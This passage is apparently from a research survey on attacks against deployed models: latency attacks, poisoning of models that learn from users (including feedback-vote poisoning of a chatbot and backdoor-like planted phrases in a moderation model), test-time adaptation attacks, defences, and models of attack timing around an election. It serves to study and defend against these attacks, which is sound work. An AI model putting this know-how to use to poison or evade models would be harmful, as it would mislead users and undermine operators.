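These results don't fully support the team's claim that long-output attacks are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack alone made users of two models wait more than 10 seconds, and on the DeepSeek model it did more harm than the plain-text memory attack. The servers also evicted many requests during these runs, so the long outputs had evidently filled the memory without careful steering. Steering usually made the attack stronger, and also made it cheaper on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone cost slightly less than either memory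 attack. Every memory attack cost less than a dollar per run.

The attacker in this study needed query access and answers that arrive token by token. They also needed a matching copy of the model and hardware to train their memory estimate, which would be hard to arrange for a commercial service that keeps both secret. The server used vLLM's default settings, with no memory quota for each customer and no filter on inputs. At the same attack strength, delays fell sharply when the team went from two GPUs to four, and the attack no longer worked with eight.

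Wang and colleagues also replayed records of real traffic. The attack cost about 40% less in busy periods because ordinary users had already filled much of the memory. An attacker who waits for the peak therefore pays less and also does more harm. The calculation covers only one server, so it leaves out any extra machines the operator may be running at peak times.

### From a slow model to a failed service

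Most studies report how much slower a model or one of its parts becomes. Gu and colleagues set out six conditions that decide whether the service around it fails, starting with how much of the total response time the slowed part accounts for. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of that time and becomes A times slower, and the stages run one after another, the whole response becomes

1 + f × (A − 1)

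times slower. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera system of a self-driving car, slowed the stage that follows objects from frame to frame by a factor of 454 on average. The whole camera system became only 28 times slower, which is what the formula gives if tracking normally takes about 6% of the time.

A slower response may still arrive in time. If a response normally takes time T and the deadline is D, the attack makes it late only if

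A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a stage normally takes 10 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond response and the deadline is 300 milliseconds, the attacker must make that stage take more than 21 times as long to miss the deadline. Existing caps may prevent this, as the detectors' limits on boxes do when merging runs on a GPU. But a cap can also turn a delay into a different failure, such as a cut-off answer or a refused request. In AESOP, an attack on a chain of models, the operator's defences meant either accepting almost no throughput or discarding 96.7% of the data.

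Small delays can add up if the system carries work over. The SlowTrack attack creates false objects, which the tracker keeps following in later frames. In one test, the average number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from about 20 to nearly 1,700.

On a shared service, costly queries also delay people who didn't send them. Gu also led the study behind GateDrain, an attack on systems in which small devices classify easy images themselves and send uncertain ones to a shared cloud server. By making images look uncertain, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without increasing the total number of requests. This only about doubled the cloud's work, but because the cloud was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users became 2.3 to 12.8 times as long, depending on the pattern of arrivals. One version of the attack needed at most 31 queries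 per image, and the attacker only had to see whether each image was classified on the device or sent to the cloud.

The last condition is the fallback, or what the system does when an answer is late. In simulations of SlowTrack, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. A car programmed to stop safely when its camera system falls behind would be stuck instead of crashing. If the social network in the moderation example holds every post until the model has checked it, a latency attack on election day delays accurate voting information along with the false claims. If it publishes posts whenever the model takes too long, the attacker can get false claims through without finding a mistake in the model.

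## Can an attacker plant damage that appears only after the model learns from it?

An outsider can damage the model only by poisoning the data it learns from, which is possible only if the model learns from its users. Evasion and latency attacks leave the model unchanged.

Operators let models learn from use in several ways. In online learning, the operator updates the model's parameters after every small batch of new data, which suits services such as recommendation systems. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts to the unlabelled inputs it is receiving. This helps, for example, when a camera system trained on clear pictures has to work in fog. The operator of a chatbot may collect users' votes on its answers for some weeks and then retrain the model on them.

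An operator can also give the model a memory, such as stored notes from earlier conversations, without changing its parameters. If users share this memory, one of them can plant a false note that the model later reads while answering someone else. The effect resembles indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't need an outside web page. The operator can undo the damage by finding and deleting the note. A harmful change to the parameters is harder to undo because it may affect millions of them at once.

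### How accumulative poisoning works

Ordinary poisoning of a model that learns continuously tends to lower its accuracy gradually, so an operator who monitors accuracy can stop the training in time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this gradual decline. The attacker first feeds the model a long series of altered batches of data, which barely affect its accuracy but make it very sensitive to one particular "trigger" batch. When the model learns from the trigger batch, its accuracy collapses in a single update.

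A model's loss measures how wrong its answers are, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_new be the gradient on a new batch, g_test the gradient on a set of held-out examples, and β the step size. After one update, the loss on the held-out examples is roughly

new loss ≈ old loss − β × (g_test · g_new)

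The dot product g_test · g_new is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. They normally do, which is why learning from new examples also improves a model's answers to others. If the dot product is negative, learning from the new batch makes those other answers worse. For example, if the loss is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, a dot product of 1 lowers the loss to 0.4, while one of −20 raises it to 2.5.

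The attacker wants to make the dot product as negative as possible for the trigger batch. Altering only that batch can change only g_new. But both gradients also depend on the model's current parameters, so Pang and colleagues use the earlier batches to move the parameters to a point where even an unaltered trigger batch does great harm.

They also require that, at the end of this quiet phase, the loss on held-out examples be at most slightly higher than it would have been without the attack. To meet this requirement, the attacker builds each altered batch so that its update points partly in the normal learning direction and partly in the direction that makes the dot product more negative. A weight sets the balance between the two. If the harmful direction gets too much weight, accuracy drops visibly during the quiet phase, and if it gets too little, the trigger batch has little effect.

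### From 82% to 28% in one update

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a model that had already learned from 20,000 clean updates. Its accuracy fell only from 83.38% to 82.09% after 1,000 quiet updates, but one update on an unaltered trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. Without the quiet phase, a single poisoned update cut accuracy to 72.07%. Longer preparation did more damage in another test, where 50 quiet updates did not visibly change the trigger batch's effect, but after 500, the trigger batch cut accuracy to 41.71%.

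These results come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices keep their own data and send a server only proposed changes to a shared model. The attacker altered those changes directly. The table shows the model's accuracy after the last update, by how strictly the server limited the size of the changes.

| Size limit | One poisoned update, no quiet phase | Unaltered trigger batch after the quiet phase |
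|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

If the server doesn't limit each update, an attacker hardly needs the quiet phase. A single, even larger poisoned update reduced accuracy to 10.18%, about what guessing would achieve with ten categories. The quiet phase becomes useful when the server does set a limit, because it lets the attacker spread the work over many small steps. At a limit of 1, the prepared attack still did harm, while the single poisoned update did none. The strictest limit nearly removed the effect, but it also slowed ordinary learning.

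An attacker who can only alter the training images achieves much less. Even when the attacker altered every image in every batch, accuracy fell by only about 3 to 12 points after the trigger batch. The largest drop also required changing a setting in the training program, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do. When the attacker altered 10% of each batch, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

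The main obstacles are that the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the alterations and has to know the trigger batch in advance. Query access provides neither. A surrogate model might stand in for the target, but the attacker would have to keep updating it to match a model that changes after every batch. The amount of data is a smaller obstacle. If the moderation model learned from every post in batches of 100, an attacker who wrote 10% of the posts would get through 1,000 batches in about 17 minutes, with 10,000 posts.

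It's also unclear how long the attacker could wait before using the trigger batch. Pang and colleagues used it as soon as the quiet phase ended. If an attacker prepared the model in October for an election in November, weeks of learning from clean data might undo the preparation.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

The attack that needs the least beyond query access uses the voting buttons under a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only send prompts and vote. Because the model writes the answers used in training, the attacker has to get it to state a false claim some of the time, then vote for those answers and against the true ones. When the operator retrains the model on users' votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the claim to people who ask an ordinary question.

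The team simulated this on Zephyr, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They retrained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. When the false claim was about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. With false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

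Large numbers of honest votes gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest votes mostly concern other subjects and so don't cancel them out. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the data.

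The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the false news, it generally went back to what it had learned before, even when 40% of the training examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its programs. This may be because the model could already write both safe and unsafe code and needed few examples to favor one, whereas a new "fact" has to displace what it has learned. The attack was also weaker under another common training method, with an 11% effect on multiple-choice questions and false claims in 5% of written answers.

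A moderation model is closer to the multiple-choice tests, because it can only allow a post or remove it. If the social network retrained its model on users' complaints about wrongly removed posts, an attacker might teach it to allow one particular false claim about voting. The failure would be targeted, and the model's overall accuracy would probably stay the same. The evidence for this attack is still indirect, because Hillel and colleagues assembled the poisoned records themselves and did not attack a live service, which might have filtered the feedback votes.

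### Adapting to a batch of other people's inputs

With test-time adaptation, one person's input can affect other users almost immediately. A shared service may adapt its model to a whole batch of inputs from different people before it answers any of them, so each input influences every answer. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, used this to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label to pictures that carried a particular mark, such as a small patch. The marked pictures came from other users. The attacker could not see these pictures or change them after submission, so had to get the mark into them beforehand, for instance by putting it on an object that people would photograph.

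When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the attack succeeded on about 90% of marked pictures. When the attacker's share varied between 10% and 50%, usually near the low end, the success rate fell to about 38%. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who doesn't know the correct labels would find the attack hard to spot. The attacker also needed the original model's parameters, which an attacker could get from a public release but not through a query interface.

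Half of the traffic on the social network would be 50 posts a second, or 3,000 a minute. But an attacker who knows exactly when the victims will send their inputs may need to keep up that rate for only a minute.

Federated services can adapt in this way too. Each device adjusts the shared model to its own inputs, and a server averages the results. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who controlled 5 of 10 participants and altered half of the images on each, or a quarter of all the images used for adaptation. The attacker saw the shared model in every round but not the honest participants' data. The table gives the honest participants' accuracy on two collections of deliberately degraded photographs, for one common adaptation method.

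| Model | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no attack | 56.51% | 54.28% |
| Adapting, no attack | 81.19% | 68.13% |
| Adapting, under attack | 77.95% | 55.15% |

The attack removed only a small part of the benefit of adapting on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten categories, but nearly all of it on CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred. With a second adaptation method, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell to 50.67%, lower than honest participants would have gotten with a frozen model.

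Average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100-C fell from 63.47% with 200 images per batch to 47.01% with 10. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight of each poisoned image in a small batch, though adaptation often works badly on small batches even without an attack.

### Spoiling a later round of learning

In continual learning, a model trains on new data in rounds without retraining on all the earlier data. This lets a medical model, for example, add newly described types of cancer. Most attacks on continual learning try to make the model forget what it has learned. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, instead tried to poison one round so that the model would fail to learn from a later one.

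The simplest method tested labels every example in one training round as a category that the model will meet later. When genuine examples of that category arrive, they conflict with what the model has already learned. This lowered accuracy on the later category by up to 62 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 40 points on CIFAR-10. Subtler versions, which made small changes to the images in the earlier round, had mixed effects and sometimes improved accuracy on the later category.

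Kluss and Bunzel's results suggest a simple check for such attacks, although they warn that the attacks are hard to detect in advance because the category they target hasn't arrived yet. If every picture of a 2 carries the label 9, the model never learns what a 2 is, and a test on correctly labelled 2s will reveal it. The subtler versions also lowered accuracy on the category taught in the poisoned round, by up to 70 points in one case. An operator would miss this only by testing on corrupted data or not testing that category at all. The attacker also controlled all the data in a round, which is much more plausible for a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into the database than for an ordinary user.

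### When a defence can work in theory

How often the attacker poisons the data also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) describes a model that learns for T rounds, K of which the attacker poisons. Attacks are infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long the learning continues, and frequent if K grows in proportion to T. An attacker who has poisoned 10 of the first 100 rounds could fit either definition, depending on whether they continue.

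For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan describe a defence that gradually brings the model's error back towards its normal level, even if the alterations are very large. If frequent alterations consistently push the model in one direction, none of the methods Hu and Duan study can guarantee recovery, even when each alteration is small, because the system can't distinguish the attack from a real change in the data. If frequent alterations are limited in size and average out to zero, the model can still learn, but more slowly.

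These proofs cover methods that keep the parameters close to their previous values in each round, and the main guarantees assume a linear model. The proofs also assume an attacker who knows the model's current state, so an outsider with only query access would be weaker.

The guarantee for infrequent attacks gives little assurance about the model's error on any particular date. An attacker who wants the model to fail during one election can succeed even if it later recovers. The extra error the guarantee allows is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned rounds and T is the total number of rounds. With 10 poisoned rounds, K²/T is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 1,000. The social network updates its model every 30 days, so 100 rounds would take more than eight years.

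### Who chooses the date

An attacker can control when the damage appears by choosing when to send the last inputs if the model learns from each batch as it arrives, but with scheduled retraining, the timing depends on the operator's schedule.

Suppose the social network releases new versions on day 0, day 30 and day 60, and stops collecting data seven days before each release to train and test the model. The election is on day 40. Complaints the attacker files by day 23 can affect the version in use on election day. A complaint filed on day 24 affects only the version released on day 60, 20 days after the election. The attacker may not know this cutoff, and won't find out whether the poisoning worked until day 30. That leaves ten days to switch to an ordinary evasion attack, which takes two days to prepare.

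The attacker can choose when to use a planted weakness, even though the operator decides when it enters service, because the weakness can work like a backdoor. If the attacker teaches the model to allow a particular unusual phrase, the new version may seem normal from day 30 until the attacker starts posting that phrase on day 40. By contrast, a false claim planted in a chatbot can surface as soon as anyone asks about the subject, and somebody may report it before the attacker's chosen date.

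### Checking data before the model learns from it

An operator can try to filter out poisoned data. Pang and colleagues ran four standard detectors on their altered images, and the detectors rated accumulative poisoning as more normal than ordinary poisoning. Filters that discard inputs the model is uncertain about failed in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests because the model was more confident about the attacker's images than about benign ones.

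An older copy of the model can help an operator detect this kind of poison. In the method from *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the operator runs each new example through both the current model and an earlier version and measures how much their outputs differ. The attacker has tailored the poison to the current model, so the older version tends to respond differently. On CIFAR-10, comparing the current model's outputs with those of a much earlier version separated poisoned images from clean ones far better than using the current model's outputs alone, which barely separated them. The difference in outputs also depended more on the older version's age for poisoned images than for images from an unrelated dataset, which may help an operator distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the data.

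The defence then corrects only the suspicious examples, because correcting every example would harm learning from clean data. It probably works less well against false votes or wrong labels, since an attacker can submit those without tailoring them to the current model.

Limits on each source's influence also help, but capping the attacker's share of the data would do little against poisoned votes, because their number matters more than their share. If the operator counts at most five votes per account in each update, an attacker needs 40 accounts to cast the 200 votes used in the main experiment. This makes the attack somewhat harder, but 40 is far fewer than the 17,280 accounts needed to flood the social network on election day. The operator could also limit how many votes about the same claim enter one update, but might then ignore many honest complaints about a common mistake.

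For models that adapt to incoming batches, an operator can average the parameters over time so that no single batch has much influence. This cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but the rate rose back to about 41% when they blurred, cropped or flipped the attacker's images.

### Testing the new version and going back to an old one

Accumulative poisoning depends on each update reaching users before anyone has tested it. An operator who first applies an update to a private copy would see accuracy fall to 27.66% and could choose not to deploy that version. Testing after every batch takes a lot of computation, but the operator can group many updates into one release and test them together.

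Undoing only the last update restores the model's accuracy to 82.09% but leaves it just as sensitive to the same trigger batch. To remove the attacker's preparation as well, the operator in that experiment would have to go back 1,000 updates, to a version saved before the quiet phase.

Feedback poisoning requires more specific tests, because a model can learn a false claim while its general scores stay the same. Before the last release ahead of an election, the social network could test the new version on many false statements about where and when to vote. Knowing which subjects matter that month makes the tests easier to choose, but the network can't foresee every wording an attacker might have taught the model to allow.

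Hu and Duan automate the decision to undo updates. Their defence compares the two most recent updates in a way that removes the influence of earlier rounds, then checks whether the result is unusually large. If it is, the system discards both updates, because it can't tell which one the attacker poisoned. In tests on two image collections with 10 of 100 rounds poisoned, the check detected every attack. On one of the collections, the attacks were hard to detect from accuracy alone.

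The model loses two rounds of learning with every alarm, which is 60 days of updates on the social network's schedule. Hu and Duan acknowledge that this defence could reject everything under frequent attacks. For that case, they propose a different defence that makes the model harder to move in the directions where poison would do most damage. If the operator relies on the rejection rule alone, an attacker could keep the model out of date on election day by submitting poison obvious enough to set off the alarm.

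## When would an attacker choose to strike?

An attacker with a working attack can use it now or save it for a better time. Using it may alert the operator, who can then fix the weakness. Waiting is also risky because the operator may replace the model or someone else may find the same weakness first. Researchers have studied this choice most closely for ordinary software, where governments stockpile zero-day exploits (attacks that use a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about).

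In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a small mathematical model of an attacker's decision about when to strike. A defender can also use it to estimate how high the stakes would have to be before the attacker used a hidden exploit.

### The value of an unused exploit

The model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period the attacker sees the current stakes, s, meaning how much a strike would gain in that period. The attacker knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when. The decision also depends on these quantities:

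- Persistence, P, is the probability that an exploit will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does use it now.
- The discount rate, w, is the value today of one unit of gain a period from now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker strikes.

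The attacker chooses only the threshold T. Let G(T) be the average gain from a strike under that threshold, and let V be the value of a working exploit at the start of a period.

If the stakes reach T, the attacker strikes, gains G(T) on average, and has a probability S of still holding an exploit worth V in the next period. That outcome is worth G(T) + wSV. If the stakes are below T, the attacker waits, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

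V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

V appears on both sides. Moving every term that contains it to the left gives

V × [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)] = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T)

and therefore

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

With a low threshold, the attacker strikes often, gains less each time and tends to lose the exploit sooner. The best threshold maximizes V.

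### An example with a die

Axelrod and Iliev let the roll of a die set the stakes each year, so that every value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. Take P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. Then 1 − wP is 0.28 and w(P − S) is 0.36. An attacker who strikes on a 4 or higher does so half the time and gains 5 on average, so

V = 0.5 × 5 / (0.28 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 2.5 / 0.46 = 5.43

An attacker who also strikes on a 3 does so two-thirds of the time and gains 4.5 on average:

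V = (2/3) × 4.5 / (0.28 + (2/3) × 0.36) = 3 / 0.52 = 5.77

| Threshold | Chance of striking in a period | Average gain per strike | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, though 2 is almost as good. This attacker loses far more by being too patient than by being too impatient. Striking every year loses about 5% of the best possible value, while waiting for a 6 loses about half.

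The same equation gives a simpler rule for a single period. A strike gains s but lowers the exploit's chance of survival from P to S, so the attacker loses w(P − S)V. The attacker should strike if s is larger than that loss. Here the loss is 0.36 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 is slightly too low and the attacker should wait for at least a 3.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

High persistence favours waiting because the attacker risks little by holding on to the exploit. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold rose from 1 at a persistence of 0.1 to 4 at a persistence of 1. High stealth favours striking sooner, because an attacker who can probably use the exploit again loses little by using it now. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold was 3 for stealth of up to 0.4, but 1 once stealth reached 0.7.

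Rare, very high stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and P, S and w stay the same, the attacker should now skip a roll of 3 and strike on a 4 or higher. Axelrod and Iliev consider such skewed stakes more realistic for international affairs, where the most important events matter far more than typical ones. An election is a similarly high-stakes event for someone who wants to spread false voting information.

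Persistence and stealth are hard to estimate, even for software. Axelrod and Iliev cite figures showing that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, and that over three years other people rediscovered about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers. Those figures suggest persistence close to 1, but they don't apply to AI models, because an operator may replace a model within weeks and remove a weakness without knowing about it.

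The evidence for the model itself is four historical cases. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low, but it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. Another case is China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan, a form of economic pressure with high persistence and very low stealth. China could have kept this power for years, but using it led other countries to invest in their own supplies. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes.

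These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated the quantities after the events, which leaves enough freedom for the model to fit almost any date. For example, they say routine Chinese cyber espionage went on while the stakes were modest because either persistence was low or stealth was high.

One of its predictions may apply to widely used AI models. When more people search for flaws, the operator is more likely to learn of each flaw before its first finder has used it. Persistence falls, so attackers should strike sooner and at lower stakes. An attacker would therefore be unwise to save a weakness for next year if thousands of people probe the chatbot every day.

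### Choosing a date instead of a threshold

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model never properly defines stakes, and that in a polarised political climate every situation seems to have high stakes. They also think it unrealistic to draw each period's stakes independently, because tomorrow's situation usually grows out of today's. Their other main objection is that the model ignores losses that build up after an attack, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany discovered that Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone had been bugged. They worry that omitting these losses may encourage early and frequent attacks.

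The complaint about losses is only partly fair, because Axelrod and Iliev do say that an attacker should count losses as part of the gain. However, a single average can't represent losses that grow over time.

Paulson and Griffin's alternative gives the value of striking at a particular time τ:

V(τ) = P^τ × w^τ × G(τ) + Σ w^t × (E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × (1 − S^(t−τ)))

The sum runs over all times t after τ. G(t) is the gain at time t, L(t) is the loss, written as a negative number, and E is the expected value. The first term is the gain from the initial strike, reduced to account for the chance that the exploit stops working during the wait. In each later period, the attack either still works, with probability S^(t−τ), or causes losses.

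Paulson and Griffin prove that an attacker should strike at once or never if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily after the strike. Waiting lowers the value of the first strike without improving anything else, so a strike that isn't worthwhile today won't be worthwhile later. The rule doesn't cover an attacker waiting for an election, because the potential gain rises as the election approaches.

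They also simulated gains that rise or fall at random each period. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the best time to strike was typically the last of ten steps when the gains moved by 5 at a time, but usually around the first step when they moved by 50. They conclude that more variable gains favour earlier strikes, but in their Stuxnet example larger movements made immediate use the best choice less often, so the effect depends on the other quantities. They also picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains had moved, which a real attacker can't do. The formula also counts later gains even if the exploit stopped working during the wait, because it applies P^τ only to the first gain.

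Neither model quite fits an election, because everyone knows its date, so a direct calculation is more useful. Suppose the attacker on the social network has a working method 60 days before the election, and each day it goes unused, it has a 98% chance of continuing to work. The chance that it still works on election day is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If the attacker can use it only once, waiting is better if an attack on election day is worth more than about 3.4 times as much as an immediate one.

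Suppose the method has a 50% chance of surviving a day on which the attacker uses it. The attacker could then strike today and perhaps again on election day, so saving the method makes sense only if a strike on election day is worth at least 6.9 times as much as one today. Discounting at 10% a year would change these figures by less than 2%. Treating the daily risk as constant is a simplification, because much of the real risk would fall on days when the operator releases a new version.

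### Picking targets from a stream

Some attackers must decide quickly and repeatedly whether to strike. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who intercepts data travelling from a self-driving car's sensors to its control system. The attacker can alter each image only as it passes. Because every attack adds to the risk of detection, the attacker is limited to altering k of the n images.

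Choosing when to strike is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. When the employer is hiring one person, the standard solution is to reject about the first 37% of candidates, then accept the first one who is better than all of them. In the k-secretary version, the employer hires k people and wants to maximize their total value.

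Mladenovic and colleagues adapt an existing solution into a method called VIRTUAL+. The attacker watches the first part of the stream without attacking and keeps a list of the k highest values seen, the lowest of which is the threshold. The attacker then attacks any input whose value reaches the threshold and replaces the lowest value on the list with the new one, so the threshold tends to rise. The attacker stops after k attacks.

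For long streams in random order, VIRTUAL+ provably achieves on average at least 42.7% of the best possible total value for k = 2, and 47.7% for k = 4. These guarantees assume that the attacker can see each input's true value. An attacker who estimates values on a surrogate model has a weaker guarantee, which depends on how often the surrogate also ranks the best inputs among its top k.

In the experiments, the attacker used a surrogate model to alter each image and took the surrogate's loss as the image's value, without ever querying the target model. The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded when the attacker chose images at random or used VIRTUAL+. The last column is a benchmark for an ideal attacker who knows the whole stream and the target's loss on every altered image. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. FGSM and PGD are methods of altering images. PGD makes many small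 adjustments instead of one and is normally stronger.

| Images and target | Method | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Whole stream known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model | FGSM | 59.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary model | FGSM | 66.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, model trained on attacked images | FGSM | 32.6% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, model trained on attacked images | FGSM | 2.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
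| MNIST, ordinary model | PGD | 67.2% | 49.3% | 49.8% |

Choosing targets carefully usually helped attackers a great deal. Training CIFAR-10 models on attacked images protected them against attacks on random images, but a selective attacker succeeded against them more often than against ordinary models. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that high surrogate loss was a more reliable sign of success on the specially trained models. An operator who reports only average robustness could therefore badly underestimate an attacker who can choose which images to attack.

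In the last row, the attacker would have done better to pick images at random. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD attacks on MNIST failed even when the surrogate's loss was high, which could mislead an attacker using VIRTUAL+. But that doesn't explain why the ideal attacker, who chose by the target's own loss, did hardly any better.

This attacker needed no queries but had to intercept other people's data, which requires much more than query access. The attacker also chose the inputs that were easiest to get wrong, which are not always the ones where a mistake does the most harm. Someone waiting for an important day could apply the same rule to the stakes without knowing in advance how often high stakes occur. But the secretary problem assumes that watching has no downside. If a method has a 98% chance of surviving each day, an attacker who spends the first 37 of 100 days watching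 has less than an even chance that it still works afterwards.

### Striking when an action matters

The harm a mistake does can change from one moment to the next. This is especially clear with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards to choose a series of actions. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such an agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, and that small changes to its inputs can mislead it just as they mislead an image classifier.

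Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Making the agent move the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far away, but makes it miss if the ball is close. They judge how much a moment matters by how strongly the agent prefers one action:

c = probability of the most preferred action − probability of the least preferred action

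The attacker alters the agent's input image only when c reaches a chosen threshold. If the agent gives moving up a probability of 0.95 and moving down 0.05, c is the difference, 0.9, and an attack is probably worthwhile. If both probabilities are near 0.5, c is near 0 and the attacker waits.

In tests on five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps reduced the agents' scores as much as attacking every step. The attacker had to read the agent's preferences at every step and alter what the agent saw, which requires far more than query access. The strength of a preference also only roughly indicates how much a step matters, since an agent can strongly prefer an action that makes little difference.

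Later attacks estimate the harm more directly. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that predicts, for each of the next several steps, how much future reward a group of agents would lose if an attack began then. The prediction includes losses from the follow-up attacks as well as the first, so the planner favours moments when the group would struggle to recover.

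Timing an attack is much harder without inside access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attacks built on a substitute agent often transfer poorly, because they fit that agent too closely and the target makes decisions differently. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that attacks on deployed agents usually assume knowledge an attacker wouldn't have. The method in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs less inside access. The attacker identifies critical moments and disrupts the target by interacting with it, without seeing its internal workings. This only works where the attacker can take part, such as in a game or a market.

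### When people stop trusting the model

A person often sees a model's answer before anyone acts on it. After a few obvious mistakes, that person may start ignoring the model, so later attacks would have no effect. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, studied how this changes the best time to attack.

One analysis describes a person who completes a series of tasks with a model's help. The person's reliance on the model is a number that rises after good answers and falls after bad ones. While reliance is at or above a threshold, the person accepts the model's answers. Below it, the person decides alone, and the attacker can't influence that decision.

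To compare the formulas with numbers, suppose there are ten tasks. Without an attack, the model gets 20% of them wrong, while the person gets 10% wrong. An attacked answer is always wrong. The person trusts the model at first and loses trust after one attack.

| Tasks attacked | Expected wrong decisions in ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First two | 1.9 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
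| First and last, with trust restored from the fifth task | 3.3 |

An attack on the first task leaves the person better off than no attack, because it makes them stop relying on a model that is less accurate than they are. Attacking the last two tasks does slightly less harm than attacking only the last one, because the first attack lowers the person's trust in the model before the second. Two attacks work best when they are far enough apart for trust to recover in between.

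Fan and colleagues then simulated ten tasks with zero to ten attacks. In their main setting, two attacks did the most harm, and further attacks either added no harm or reduced it. The most harmful pair came at the beginning and the end. The most harmful number of attacks changed slightly when they varied the accuracy of the model and the person. People who trusted the model too readily were more vulnerable.

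The exact timing deserves less confidence than the general pattern, because the advantage of attacking at the very start may come from the numbers chosen for the simulation that compared pairs of attacks. In that simulation, an attacked answer scored 0.3 and any other answer 0.7. Reliance started at 0.8, and the person trusted the model as long as reliance was at least 0.7. After each task, the new reliance was 80% of the old value plus 20% of the latest score. An attack on the first task lowers reliance to exactly 0.7, so the person still trusts the model. An attack on the second task lowers it to 0.684, and it can never get back to 0.7 because ordinary answers score only 0.7.

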